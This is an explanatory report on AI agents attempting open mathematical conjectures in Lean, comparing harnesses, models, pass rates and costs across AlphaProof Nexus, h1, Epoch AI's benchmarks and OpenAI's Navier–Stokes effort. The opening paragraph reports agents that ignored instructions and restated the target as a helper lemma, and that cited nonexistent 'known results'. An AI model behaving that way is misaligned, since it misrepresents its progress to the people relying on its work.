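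Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best sketches from a sample of failed searches. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in a slightly different form, and instructions not to do this had no effect. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent called known results but that did not exist. An attempt can evidently go on like this for a long time without making progress.

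The paper gives a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, which explicitly excludes the search for problems the agent could solve. At $300 for each of the 353 statements, the total would be about $106,000, or $11,800 per resolved statement and $26,500 per unambiguously resolved problem. The real total was probably higher because every failed search ran for the full 3,000 episodes.

### Ten independent copies against ten coordinated ones

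After the main run, the researchers tested simpler agents on the nine solved statements. For each statement, they made 100 independent attempts with the basic agent and ten with the full agent, with each full-agent attempt using ten copies. The basic agent solved all nine at least once. This surprised the researchers, because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the project was being planned. They credit better language models and the feedback from Lean. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

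The *AlphaProof Nexus* paper charts the individual pass rates and costs for six of the nine problems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, averages these pass rates. The basic agent succeeded 36% of the time with one attempt, 63% with three and 82% with ten. The full agent succeeded 72% of the time with one attempt. That attempt uses ten coordinated copies, so the natural comparison is with ten independent attempts by the basic agent, which did better on average.

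Erdős 125 is the clearest exception. It concerns sums of two numbers, one with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether such sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, in the sense of lower density. The agent proved that they do not, using near-coincidences between powers of 3 and powers of 4. The full agent found a proof in half of its attempts, while the 100 basic attempts, split into ten groups of ten, produced only one successful group. On this problem and Erdős 138, the full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the agents without a shared database. On the others, it was about half as cost-efficient.

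The comparison favours the full agent because it includes only statements that this agent had already solved. If the basic agent could have solved some of the other 344, the test would not have shown it.

### How h1 works

Meta's h1 is a simple loop like the basic agent, but with better tools and a more careful way of carrying work forward.

1. The model receives the original statement and its current working file. After the first round it also gets a summary of earlier work and the latest error report.
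2. It reasons and calls tools for a limited number of turns. It can edit the file, search Lean's mathematical library or test a fragment of a proof. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns errors and remaining goals.
3. The model submits the file. If it runs out of turns, the harness forces a submission.
4. A separate validator compares the submission with the original statement. It rejects changed statements, unfinished steps and new axioms, and can accept a disproof as well as a proof.
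5. If the validator rejects the file, a language model condenses the record into a summary of verified progress, failed approaches and useful lemma names. The loop then returns to the first step.

The loop continues until the validator accepts a proof or the money runs out. All the rounds together count as one attempt. The most rounds an accepted proof took was 1,123, on a competition problem, and another accepted proof took 95 hours of active running time.

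A large budget doesn't help if the model stops early, so the prompts instruct it to keep going even if a problem is famous or open. They also instruct the summarising model not to repeat any claim that the problem is impossible. Moalla and colleagues tested these detailed prompts on six Erdős problems with a cap of $150 per attempt. One attempt with them did better than six with one-line prompts.

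The summaries also matter. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition, the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 554 without the reflection step and 598 with it, while the estimated cost per problem fell from $1.96 to $1.08. The unit distance results didn't show whether long attempts do better because the model builds on its failures or only because it avoids starting over. This experiment supports the first explanation, at least for competition problems, though it compares single runs. The model also benefits from starting with a fresh context from time to time. On 100 of the Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 with a summary after every turn, 72 with one after every ten and 60 with one after every 200.

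### One long attempt against several

Moalla and colleagues made 16 attempts with h1 on each of the six Erdős problems that DeepMind had charted individually. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as DeepMind, took the problem statements from DeepMind's public release with the proofs removed, and cut off internet access. All 16 attempts on Erdős 125 ended in Lean timeouts that the harness could not recover from, and the main comparison excludes that problem.

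| Search | Pass rate, five problems | Mean cost of a successful search, five problems | Pass rate with Erdős 125 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One h1 attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 68.8% |
| Three attempts by the basic agent | 75.4% | $191 | 63.4% |
| One attempt by the full agent | 76% | $317 | 71.7% |

On five of the six problems, one long h1 attempt has a higher success rate and a lower cost than either of DeepMind's agents. With the sixth included, the full agent has a slightly higher pass rate than h1. The timeouts are weak evidence about whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could prove Erdős 125 in h1, but a user would still have paid for 16 failures.

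The first two rows also differ in tools, since the basic agent has no dedicated search tools. Such details can matter a great deal. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 cap, AxProverBase, a simple loop like the basic agent, solved 18 of the 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. So some of h1's advantage over three basic attempts may come from its tools rather than from running longer.

Comparing h1 with itself avoids this difficulty. With failures included, one long attempt solved 82.5% of the five problems on average, at a mean cost of $138. Reaching at least that rate with three shorter parallel attempts cost $202, so the long attempt was about a third cheaper. Repeating the full-length attempt raised the rate further, to an average of 96% with three attempts and nearly 100% with ten.

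The average hides large differences between the problems. An overall rate of 82.5% means 66 successes in 80 attempts, and only one split of these across the five problems also gives the published rates for three and six attempts: 16, 16, 15, 13 and 6 successes out of 16. Across four of the five problems, 94% of attempts succeeded. Repetition can't raise such a rate by much, and running three copies of the search mostly proves the same result more than once. The result may be quite different on problems where most attempts fail.

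Erdős 152 seems to have been the hard problem. Ten parallel attempts at it reached a pass rate of 87.5% for a mean spend of $483, including failures. Among the smaller numbers of attempts the researchers tried, none beat that rate until the mean spend reached $535, when six longer attempts reached 94.2%. More attempts therefore did better than longer ones over part of the spending range. The evidence is thin, however, because the two rates are based on only two and five successes, respectively, out of 16 attempts.

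Repetition works best when successful attempts vary widely in length. Moalla and colleagues give a made-up example in which an attempt solves the problem for $1 with probability 0.8, solves it for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. One attempt costs $20.80 on average. Running two in parallel, and stopping both once either succeeds, costs $9.92 on average because there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds for $1. It also raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%. Long attempts work better when every attempt needs a lot of work to succeed. That is plausible for Lean proofs, which may run to hundreds of lines, but nobody knows in advance whether it is true of a particular unsolved conjecture.

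### What "conditional on success" leaves out

The costs in the table are averages over only the searches that found a proof. When three attempts run in parallel and one succeeds, the measure counts what all three had spent by then. When all three fail, the average excludes their cost, and the failure only lowers the pass rate. Moalla and colleagues used this measure because DeepMind had not published the cost of its failed searches.

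Let p be the pass rate of a search, s the mean cost of a successful one and f the mean cost of a failed one. Someone who repeats the search until it works will fail 1/p − 1 times on average before the first success, so the expected cost of a proof is

s + f(1 − p)/p.

The conditional cost leaves out failed attempts. On Erdős 125, the full agent succeeded half the time, so each success comes with an average of one failure. If a failed search costs about as much as a successful one, the average cost of a proof, including failures, is twice the conditional cost. For groups of ten basic attempts, which succeeded 10% of the time, it is ten times the conditional cost. h1 has no conditional cost for Erdős 125 because it did not solve the problem.

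The mean spend for Erdős 152 already includes groups of attempts that failed, so dividing it by the pass rate gives the cost per proof. A group of ten attempts costs $483 on average and succeeds 87.5% of the time, which works out to $552 per proof. A group of six longer attempts costs $535 and succeeds 94.2% of the time, or $568 per proof. Across all five problems, a single h1 attempt costs $138 and succeeds 82.5% of the time, or $167 per proof. That is 38% more than the $121 average for successful attempts alone, and the gap would be larger if fewer attempts had succeeded.

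### Five solved problems and 236 open ones

They succeeded largely because of how the problems were chosen. DeepMind's full agent, using the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already solved all of them and failed on 344 other statements. The problems were open then, but by the time of Meta's experiment the researchers knew that the model could find proofs. Moalla and colleagues also compared different prompts on these problems, which may have tuned h1 to them slightly. Their experiment reasonably compares harnesses, but its pass rates don't apply to conjectures that no AI has solved.

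The same paper contains a better guide to open problems. h1 settled eight of the 236 targets from Formal Conjectures that the researchers had selected as open, or 3.4%. The eight proofs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the pass rate was far below the 82.5% on the five Erdős problems.

Two of the eight are variants of Erdős problems. One of these concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that colouring the numbers from 1 to N in two colours always produces k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. h1 proved that W(k) grows faster than 2^k. Of the other six, three are conjectures about integer sequences, two are about graphs, and one is about whether a certain highly entangled quantum state exists. The paper doesn't report what the 236 searches cost. The average cost per settled target would be 29.5 times the price of a search,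 compared with 39 times for DeepMind's nine statements.

The rates of 3.4% and 2.5% are too close to show progress, because with so few successes the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 6% for the first and from about 1% to 5% for the second. The sets also differ, and other AI systems had probably already tried and failed to solve any target that was still open when Meta made its selection.

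Both projects also produced valid proofs of the wrong statements. The full agent first settled two of the Erdős problems under an unintended meaning of "density" and had to solve them again after a correction. h1 disproved a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem, because the Lean statement lacked a necessary condition. Moalla and colleagues do not count such results among the eight.

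### A newer model in the same loop

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed shows how much of an improvement comes from the model. Moalla and colleagues did this with h1 on 100 randomly chosen Formal Conjectures entries that mathematicians had already solved. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 at a cap of $25 per problem and 73 at $150, so six times the budget added seven solutions. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 66 at a cap below $9, little more than a third of the $25 cap, and eventually solved 78.

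The saving comes despite GPT-5.6 Sol's higher token prices. At the prices used in the paper, each kind of token costs 2.5 times as much as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least for inputs of ordinary length. Part of the saving comes from caching, which lets a provider charge much less for text that the model has recently read. GPT-5.6 Sol took 94% of its input from the cache on these problems, compared with 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The saving in dollars is therefore not a direct measure of the saving in computation.

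A low price can also make up for much of what a model lacks in ability. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 64 of the 100 problems at an estimated cap of $4.89, even though a configuration error had switched off its reflection step. All these problems have published or otherwise known solutions, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this.

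In one case, a newer model succeeded where longer and repeated attempts with an older model had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to prove a known theorem in group theory in eleven h1 attempts, which took 255 hours and cost $6,000 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in the same harness. Opus 4.7 also proved it, in a little over three hours, when another harness, MerLean, broke the proof into a tree of 32 parts.

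The researchers also compared three models on the six Erdős problems, with a cap of $300 per attempt. They made 16 attempts per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, nine with GPT-5.4 and ten with Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results as charts. But DeepMind found the six problems by running Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the set leaves out any problem that one of the other models could solve and Gemini could not. The samples are also small, and the $300 cap buys different amounts of output: 25 million tokens from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its standard price, 20 million from GPT-5.4 and 12 million from Opus 4.6.

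## OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős: similar tests on obscure and famous conjectures

AlphaProof Nexus and h1 both took their open problems from conjectures that volunteers had translated into Lean, which could include both obscure and famous problems. In August and September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published two benchmarks that test the two kinds separately. OEIS Open has 492 conjectures about integer sequences, most of which have probably had little attention. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. In both, a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access and on a fixed budget. The best models resolved more than 40% of a sample of the OEIS Open conjectures, but four of the five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős resolved none.

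### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public catalogue whose contributors record conjectures about the sequences. The AlphaProof Nexus team started with 2,649 open conjectures and used Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, not famous and well suited to automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated these into Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned 492 of them into a benchmark that any language model can attempt.

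The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures. In 2018, for example, he conjectured that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35 and so on (the binomial coefficients "2k + 1 choose k"). A model disproved this for $7 by showing that 800,322,180 is not such a sum. For 47% of the conjectures, the catalogue entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so probably few people had ever worked on them.

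Adamczewski's basic agent is a plain loop in which the model can run commands, edit files and check its remaining budget. Three models attempted the full set once, with a cap of $50 per conjecture. Five models attempted a random subset of 100 conjectures, called OEIS Open Lite, with a cap of $200.

| Model | Full set, $50 cap | Mean cost of a successful attempt at that cap | Lite, $200 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
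| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | 28–29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | 36–41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | 36–41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not run | | 44% |

The ranges cover three versions of the agent, which the first three models all used on the subset.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%). AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the same set, at a similar cost per success. Adamczewski takes this as a sign that a simple harness with general tools can beat an elaborate search. But AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Because both the model and the harness differed, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from either.

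The costs in the table are averages over successes only. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures, and if each failure used its full $50 budget, the failures cost $17,250. Including them would raise the cost per resolved conjecture to about $127, nearly 13 times the $10 in the table.

### The curves of score against budget

Adamczewski recorded how much each successful attempt had cost by the time it succeeded. For example, the share of conjectures resolved for at most $20 estimates the model's score with a $20 cap. A single run therefore gives a curve of scores at different budgets. The estimate is imperfect because the agent is told its budget and might work differently with a smaller one.

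Each model's score rises by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau by $200. The scores in the table fit this fairly well. At that rate, going from $50 to $200 should add about 6 points, and the models gained between 6 and 15, although this compares the full set with a random sample of it.

Gaining ten percentage points per tenfold increase in spending soon becomes expensive. Suppose that a model resolves 34 of 100 conjectures with a cap of $20 per conjecture, 44 with a cap of $200 and 54 with a cap of $2,000, that the successes are spread evenly on a logarithmic cost scale, and that every failed attempt uses the full cap. Raising the cap from $20 to $200 then costs about $1,100 for each extra conjecture resolved. Raising it from $200 to $2,000 costs about $8,900 for each one, mostly because 46 failed attempts each use another $1,800. The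 result at $2,000 is an extrapolation, since nobody has run this benchmark with that cap.

Claude Fable 5 scored about five points more than Claude Opus 4.8. At ten points per tenfold increase in budget, that lead is equivalent to about three times the budget. Adamczewski concludes that the two newest models were not a qualitative jump on this benchmark. The gap is also about as large as the standard error of a single score.

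He also tried two changes to the agent. In one, the model could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In the other, called DeepAgent, it could delegate work to copies of itself, keep a persistent memory and maintain a to-do list. Neither raised the scores on the subset. With 100 conjectures and a standard error of about five points, the test could easily have missed a small benefit. Papers are also unlikely to help much with conjectures that hardly anyone has written about, so the result is weak evidence about famous problems, which have decades of partial results.

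### Hollow statements among the solutions

For some of the 147 resolved conjectures, the Lean version differs from what the proposer meant. One conjecture concerns the largest number of regions into which n overlapping five-pointed stars can divide the plane. Its Lean version leaves out the stars and defines the number of regions as the smaller of an arbitrary number and the conjectured maximum, so the maximum is correct by definition. A model proved this version for $10. Another conjecture is that a sequence matches one printed in a figure in a paper. Its Lean version, which cost $3 to resolve, defines the printed sequence as a copy of the original.

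Adamczewski did not check the 492 translations himself, and expects that some are wrong and that the wrong ones are easier to resolve. He ran Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through a second proof checker, Comparator. It rejected proofs of five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that the original checker had run out of resources to verify, which brings the total to 144. But no proof checker can detect that a conjecture was mistranslated. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models, which all face the same faulty statements, than for counting new theorems.

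### 68 conjectures chosen by Bloom

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a yardstick for AI, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. Many of those that AI systems solved had been forgotten until he listed them, and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose the problems that seemed to him the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open in August 2026. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimates that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, including the unit distance problem.

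The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems, because some problems yield more than one conjecture. For instance, the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour is 5, 6 or 7, and each value is a separate conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the choice of problems reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new insight into them might conceivably solve all seven.

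The agent is DeepAgent, with the collection of papers included in case later models can make better use of them. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (problems 74 and 126), a score of 3%. The other four models resolved none in 272 attempts, which would have cost about $80,000 if each had used the full $300.

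Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference, because Astra later made eight fresh attempts at the same two problems and succeeded every time, always for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had led on OEIS Open Lite with 44% and 43% but scored zero here, which shows that a pass rate on one list of open problems predicts little about the pass rate on another.

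### The pricing correction

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so their software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had actually spent between $545 and $572.

They corrected this afterwards by recalculating each attempt's cost from its token counts and counting only successes that had cost at most $300 at the real prices. This removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Attempts that failed with the larger budget would presumably have failed with the smaller one too. The correction can't undo the effect on Astra's pacing, though. When the model had really spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and it might have hurried if the tool had shown the correct amounts.

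By accident, the run also measured a second budget. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within $300 and three within about $550.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per resolution. That total matches 66 failures at $300 each plus the two successes. But the failed attempts actually cost around $550 each, so the run must have cost about $37,000 at list prices. It produced three resolutions, at a little over $12,000 each.

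### More attempts with the same model

Epoch AI then gave Astra further, unsystematic attempts, with larger budgets and various agent settings. Adamczewski and Bloom do not count these towards the score. In all, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once. Three of them concern graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs. A colouring of a graph gives joined points different colours, a bipartite graph needs only two colours, and a tree is a connected graph without loops.

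| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | However slowly f(n) grows without bound, is there a graph that needs infinitely many colours, although deleting at most f(n) edges makes any n of its points two-colourable? | No | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
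| 126 | Add every pair from n whole numbers. Must the number of primes dividing at least one of the sums grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | Does every graph with n points and more than n(k − 2)/2 edges contain every tree with k points, for k up to n? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to but not including 2, is there a bipartite graph such that n points can have about n^α edges, but not more, without containing it? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

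Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, have the required property, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Astra proved that the largest number can be below any given fraction of 2^n when n is large enough. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962, and Bloom describes its proof as surprisingly short and elegant. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five.

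Problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, also have several solutions. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The arguments for problem 126 show that the number of primes grows at least like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2), depending on the argument. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. This pattern rests on only three problems, but one would expect it, since a model that searches widely is more likely to solve a problem that has several solutions.

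The costs also show how the success rate on a single problem depends on the budget. If Astra's four attempts at problem 126 had been stopped at $150, all would have failed. Two would have succeeded with a cap of $200, and all four with a cap of $250. Repeating short attempts would have cost more per proof than letting each attempt finish. With a $200 cap, an attempt costs $187 on average and works half the time, so a proof costs about $374, compared with $211 when every attempt finishes. For problem 74, a $100 cap raises the cost per disproof from $159 to about $266. This fits the simple picture in which an attempt needs a fixed amount of work to write out a proof after finding the idea, and writing in Lean adds to that work. These estimates assume that Astra would have worked the same way under a lower cap, and they are based on only ten attempts.

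The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved. The 14 successful attempts cost only $4,566, so about 98% of the money went on failures. Roughly $200,000 of the total was additional spending that resolved three conjectures beyond the two in the official score, at about $67,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more, and the results support this, though each additional conjecture cost much more than those in the main run.

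### What 172 failures rule out

Most of the failures were on 56 other conjectures. Astra made between two and five complete attempts at each, 172 in total, and resolved none of them. It made at most one complete attempt at each of the remaining seven conjectures.

If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^172, which drops below 5% when p exceeds 1.7%. So 1.7% is a rough 95% upper bound on the average success rate for these conjectures. The calculation pools attempts across conjectures, budgets and settings, and treats them as independent. The bound on the average still holds if some conjectures are harder than others, because for a given average, unequal success rates make 172 straight failures less likely. However, it does not apply to individual conjectures. Three failures on one conjecture are compatible with a success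 rate as high as 63%.

Another problem is that these 56 conjectures were grouped only because every attempt at them failed, which makes 1.7% look too strict. If Astra's one successful attempt at problem 548 had failed, its three attempts at that problem would have been added to the list of failures.

It is fairer to choose the group of conjectures before counting successes. After the main run, 65 conjectures remained that Astra had failed to resolve even with the accidental extra money. Assuming that the published counts include the main run, as the listed costs suggest, Astra made 120 complete retries on these and resolved two, problems 548 and 571. The success rate is coincidentally 1.7% again, but this time it can be used to estimate the chance that a retry succeeds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 6%.

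### A few easy problems or a small chance everywhere

Rybin suspected that a low average pass rate, like his 0.4% for GPT-5.5-Pro on minor open problems, mostly comes from a few solvable problems rather than a small chance of solving each one. Astra's repeated attempts test this with a newer model and harder problems.

Astra's 3% score does not look like a 3% chance on every conjecture. The results look much more like the hypothetical set B, in which a model solves the same two problems every time, with three intermediate cases added. If the chance were 3% on every conjecture, the probability that all eight fresh attempts at problems 74 and 126 succeed would be 0.03^8, less than one in a trillion.

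This doesn't show that the other 63 conjectures are impossible for Astra. If it had a 0.4% chance on each, there would still be about a 50% chance that all 172 attempts would fail. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 63 would yield about 0.25 solutions in total, while one attempt at each of the five solved problems would yield about 3.2, going by the observed success rates. More than 90% of the expected solutions would therefore come from the five. Rybin's view holds for Astra on this list, and someone with a large budget would learn more from trying new problems than from a tenth attempt at an old one.

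On OEIS Open, different models also tended to solve the same conjectures. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 conjectures in the subset at $200 each, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved at least 35 of those 44 in its $50 run. If Opus 4.8's successes had been scattered at random, about 13 would have been among the 44. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled an earlier record of attempts at Erdős problems, which shows similar clustering. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the success rate in January 2026 was 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

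An average such as 0.4% also depends heavily on which problems are included. GPT-5.5, a close relative of the model in Rybin's estimate, resolved 26% of the OEIS conjectures, which are minor open problems, and none of Bloom's 68. The 26% doesn't refute Rybin's figure, because Gemini had picked the OEIS conjectures partly because they suited automated proof, and GPT-5.5 could spend up to $50 on each with constant feedback from Lean.

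A near-zero pass rate on a problem can be temporary. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's online list showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed to solve at least 12 of those 17 in every complete attempt. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned these solutions in training.

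### What a Lean-only score misses

A model that finds a correct argument gets no credit unless it can also write the argument in Lean within the budget. OpenAI's original proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that Lean's mathematical library did not contain. At ten tokens a line, writing out 1.2 million lines would take 12 million tokens, about as many as $300 bought from Claude Opus 4.6 in Meta's experiments with h1. A model that found this proof during a FrontierMath Erdős attempt would almost certainly have scored zero for it.

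This makes the solved problems hard to interpret. The arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, the proof of problem 548 is a short counting argument, and the disproof of problem 1 uses linear algebra. Astra may find mainly elementary arguments, or it may have found deeper ones for other problems and run out of money while rebuilding the background theory in Lean. The published scores don't show which is true, but someone could test this by having experts read the notes from failed attempts, or by asking the same model for proofs in ordinary prose.

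The format also gives no credit for partial progress. A proof that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem would often satisfy mathematicians, because it explains why nobody can prove the conjecture yet, but the format accepts only a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A few conjectures might have neither, if they are independent of Lean's axioms.

Mistranslation is also a risk here, though smaller than in OEIS Open. Volunteers had already translated 50 of the 68 statements for Formal Conjectures. Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed these. Epoch AI was still looking for Lean experts to check them again when it published the benchmark.

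### Checking solutions without Lean

Epoch AI had deliberately avoided Lean in an earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The launch post, *FrontierMath*, explains that Lean's library lacked the foundations of many fields and that models might exploit bugs in it. The benchmark instead asks for things that an ordinary program can check, such as a polynomial with a certain symmetry that mathematicians have failed to find for decades. The contributing mathematicians rated each problem from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The pilot had 14 problems, and the benchmark had 50 by August 2026.

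Problems of this kind avoid the work of formalisation, but no model can succeed if the object does not exist. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model could still succeed by proving the conjecture false. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable for such reasons. The checking programs can also be wrong, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. It also removes problems once somebody solves them, so the benchmark doesn't produce a score for comparing models over time. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the benchmark's purpose as providing a "denominator", a fixed list against which to judge how common impressive results are.

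Two people outside Epoch AI, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the first solution, to a moderately interesting problem, by prompting GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could then solve the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own harness. Here too, several models solved the same problem, though it was the only one solved at that point.

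First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses human referees. Its problems come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have solved them but not published the proofs. The problems are therefore not open in the sense used here, though a model can't look up the answers. In the second round, thirty referees graded 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

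First Proof (2026) reports a third round, held in October, with ten new problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness that makes many calls to Astra, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra problems cost more than $900 each. In the previous round, the same harness solved seven for $3,200, and OpenAI's model at the time solved five for $117. Comparisons between the rounds are rough because the problems changed.

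Astra solved 70% of one list at $3.60 per problem and 3% of another at up to $300. The use of Lean explains part of the gap, but other models resolved around 40% of the OEIS subset in Lean, so the choice of problems probably matters more. For every First Proof problem, a research group has already found a short proof. Many good mathematicians have failed to solve the problems on Bloom's list, and nobody knows whether those problems have short proofs.

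Human referees can also accept a citation of a deep theorem, ask for minor corrections and judge whether an argument is new. But First Proof needs two or three referees for every submission, and must repeat the work for each new system. The five models in the main run of FrontierMath Erdős made 340 attempts. If each had ended in a prose proof, refereeing them this way would have required 680 to 1,020 reports, nearly all on wrong proofs.

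## OpenAI's releases of autumn 2026: thousands of problems at small budgets, a few at very large ones

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together for most of four days on a single open problem about fluid motion. It also gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published several hundred claimed results. Most of the solved problems took one agent and one prompt each.

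### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, despite viscosity, which tends to smooth its motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Its formulation has four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts, while under C and D, it can break down when a smooth outside force acts.

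On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of statements C and D by an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it in motion, and a shrinking vortex then speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. This left the unforced problem, statements A and B, open, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

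OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, a few other famous problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, which say that smooth solutions always exist, and others received C and D, which say that they sometimes don't, so nobody had to guess in advance which side was true.

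Nearly 100 agents then settled one of the easier questions in about 50 hours. They showed that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. During the effort, it also switched to a version of the model that had trained longer. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The successful group, which received such guidance, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

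All of this was one very long attempt, which people steered and during which the model changed, so it doesn't give a pass rate. OpenAI picked Navier–Stokes because it already looked promising, and took its agents off the other Millennium problems before anyone could tell whether a larger effort would have solved them.

The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems together. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. The true cost may be quite different, because OpenAI has not published a price for the internal model and the estimate leaves out everything the agents read, including much of the 2.7 million messages they sent. The Euler result was far cheaper, costing tens of thousands of dollars if its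 agents wrote at a similar rate to the others.

The 130 billion tokens average 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, an amount that a single long attempt might use. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that could not communicate, so we don't know how much cooperation helped. If each agent working alone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents would find it. In DeepMind's tests of AlphaProof Nexus, ten independent copies did slightly better on average than ten coordinated ones. However, those problems were much smaller, and a proof as long as this one may well require agents to build on each other's lemmas.

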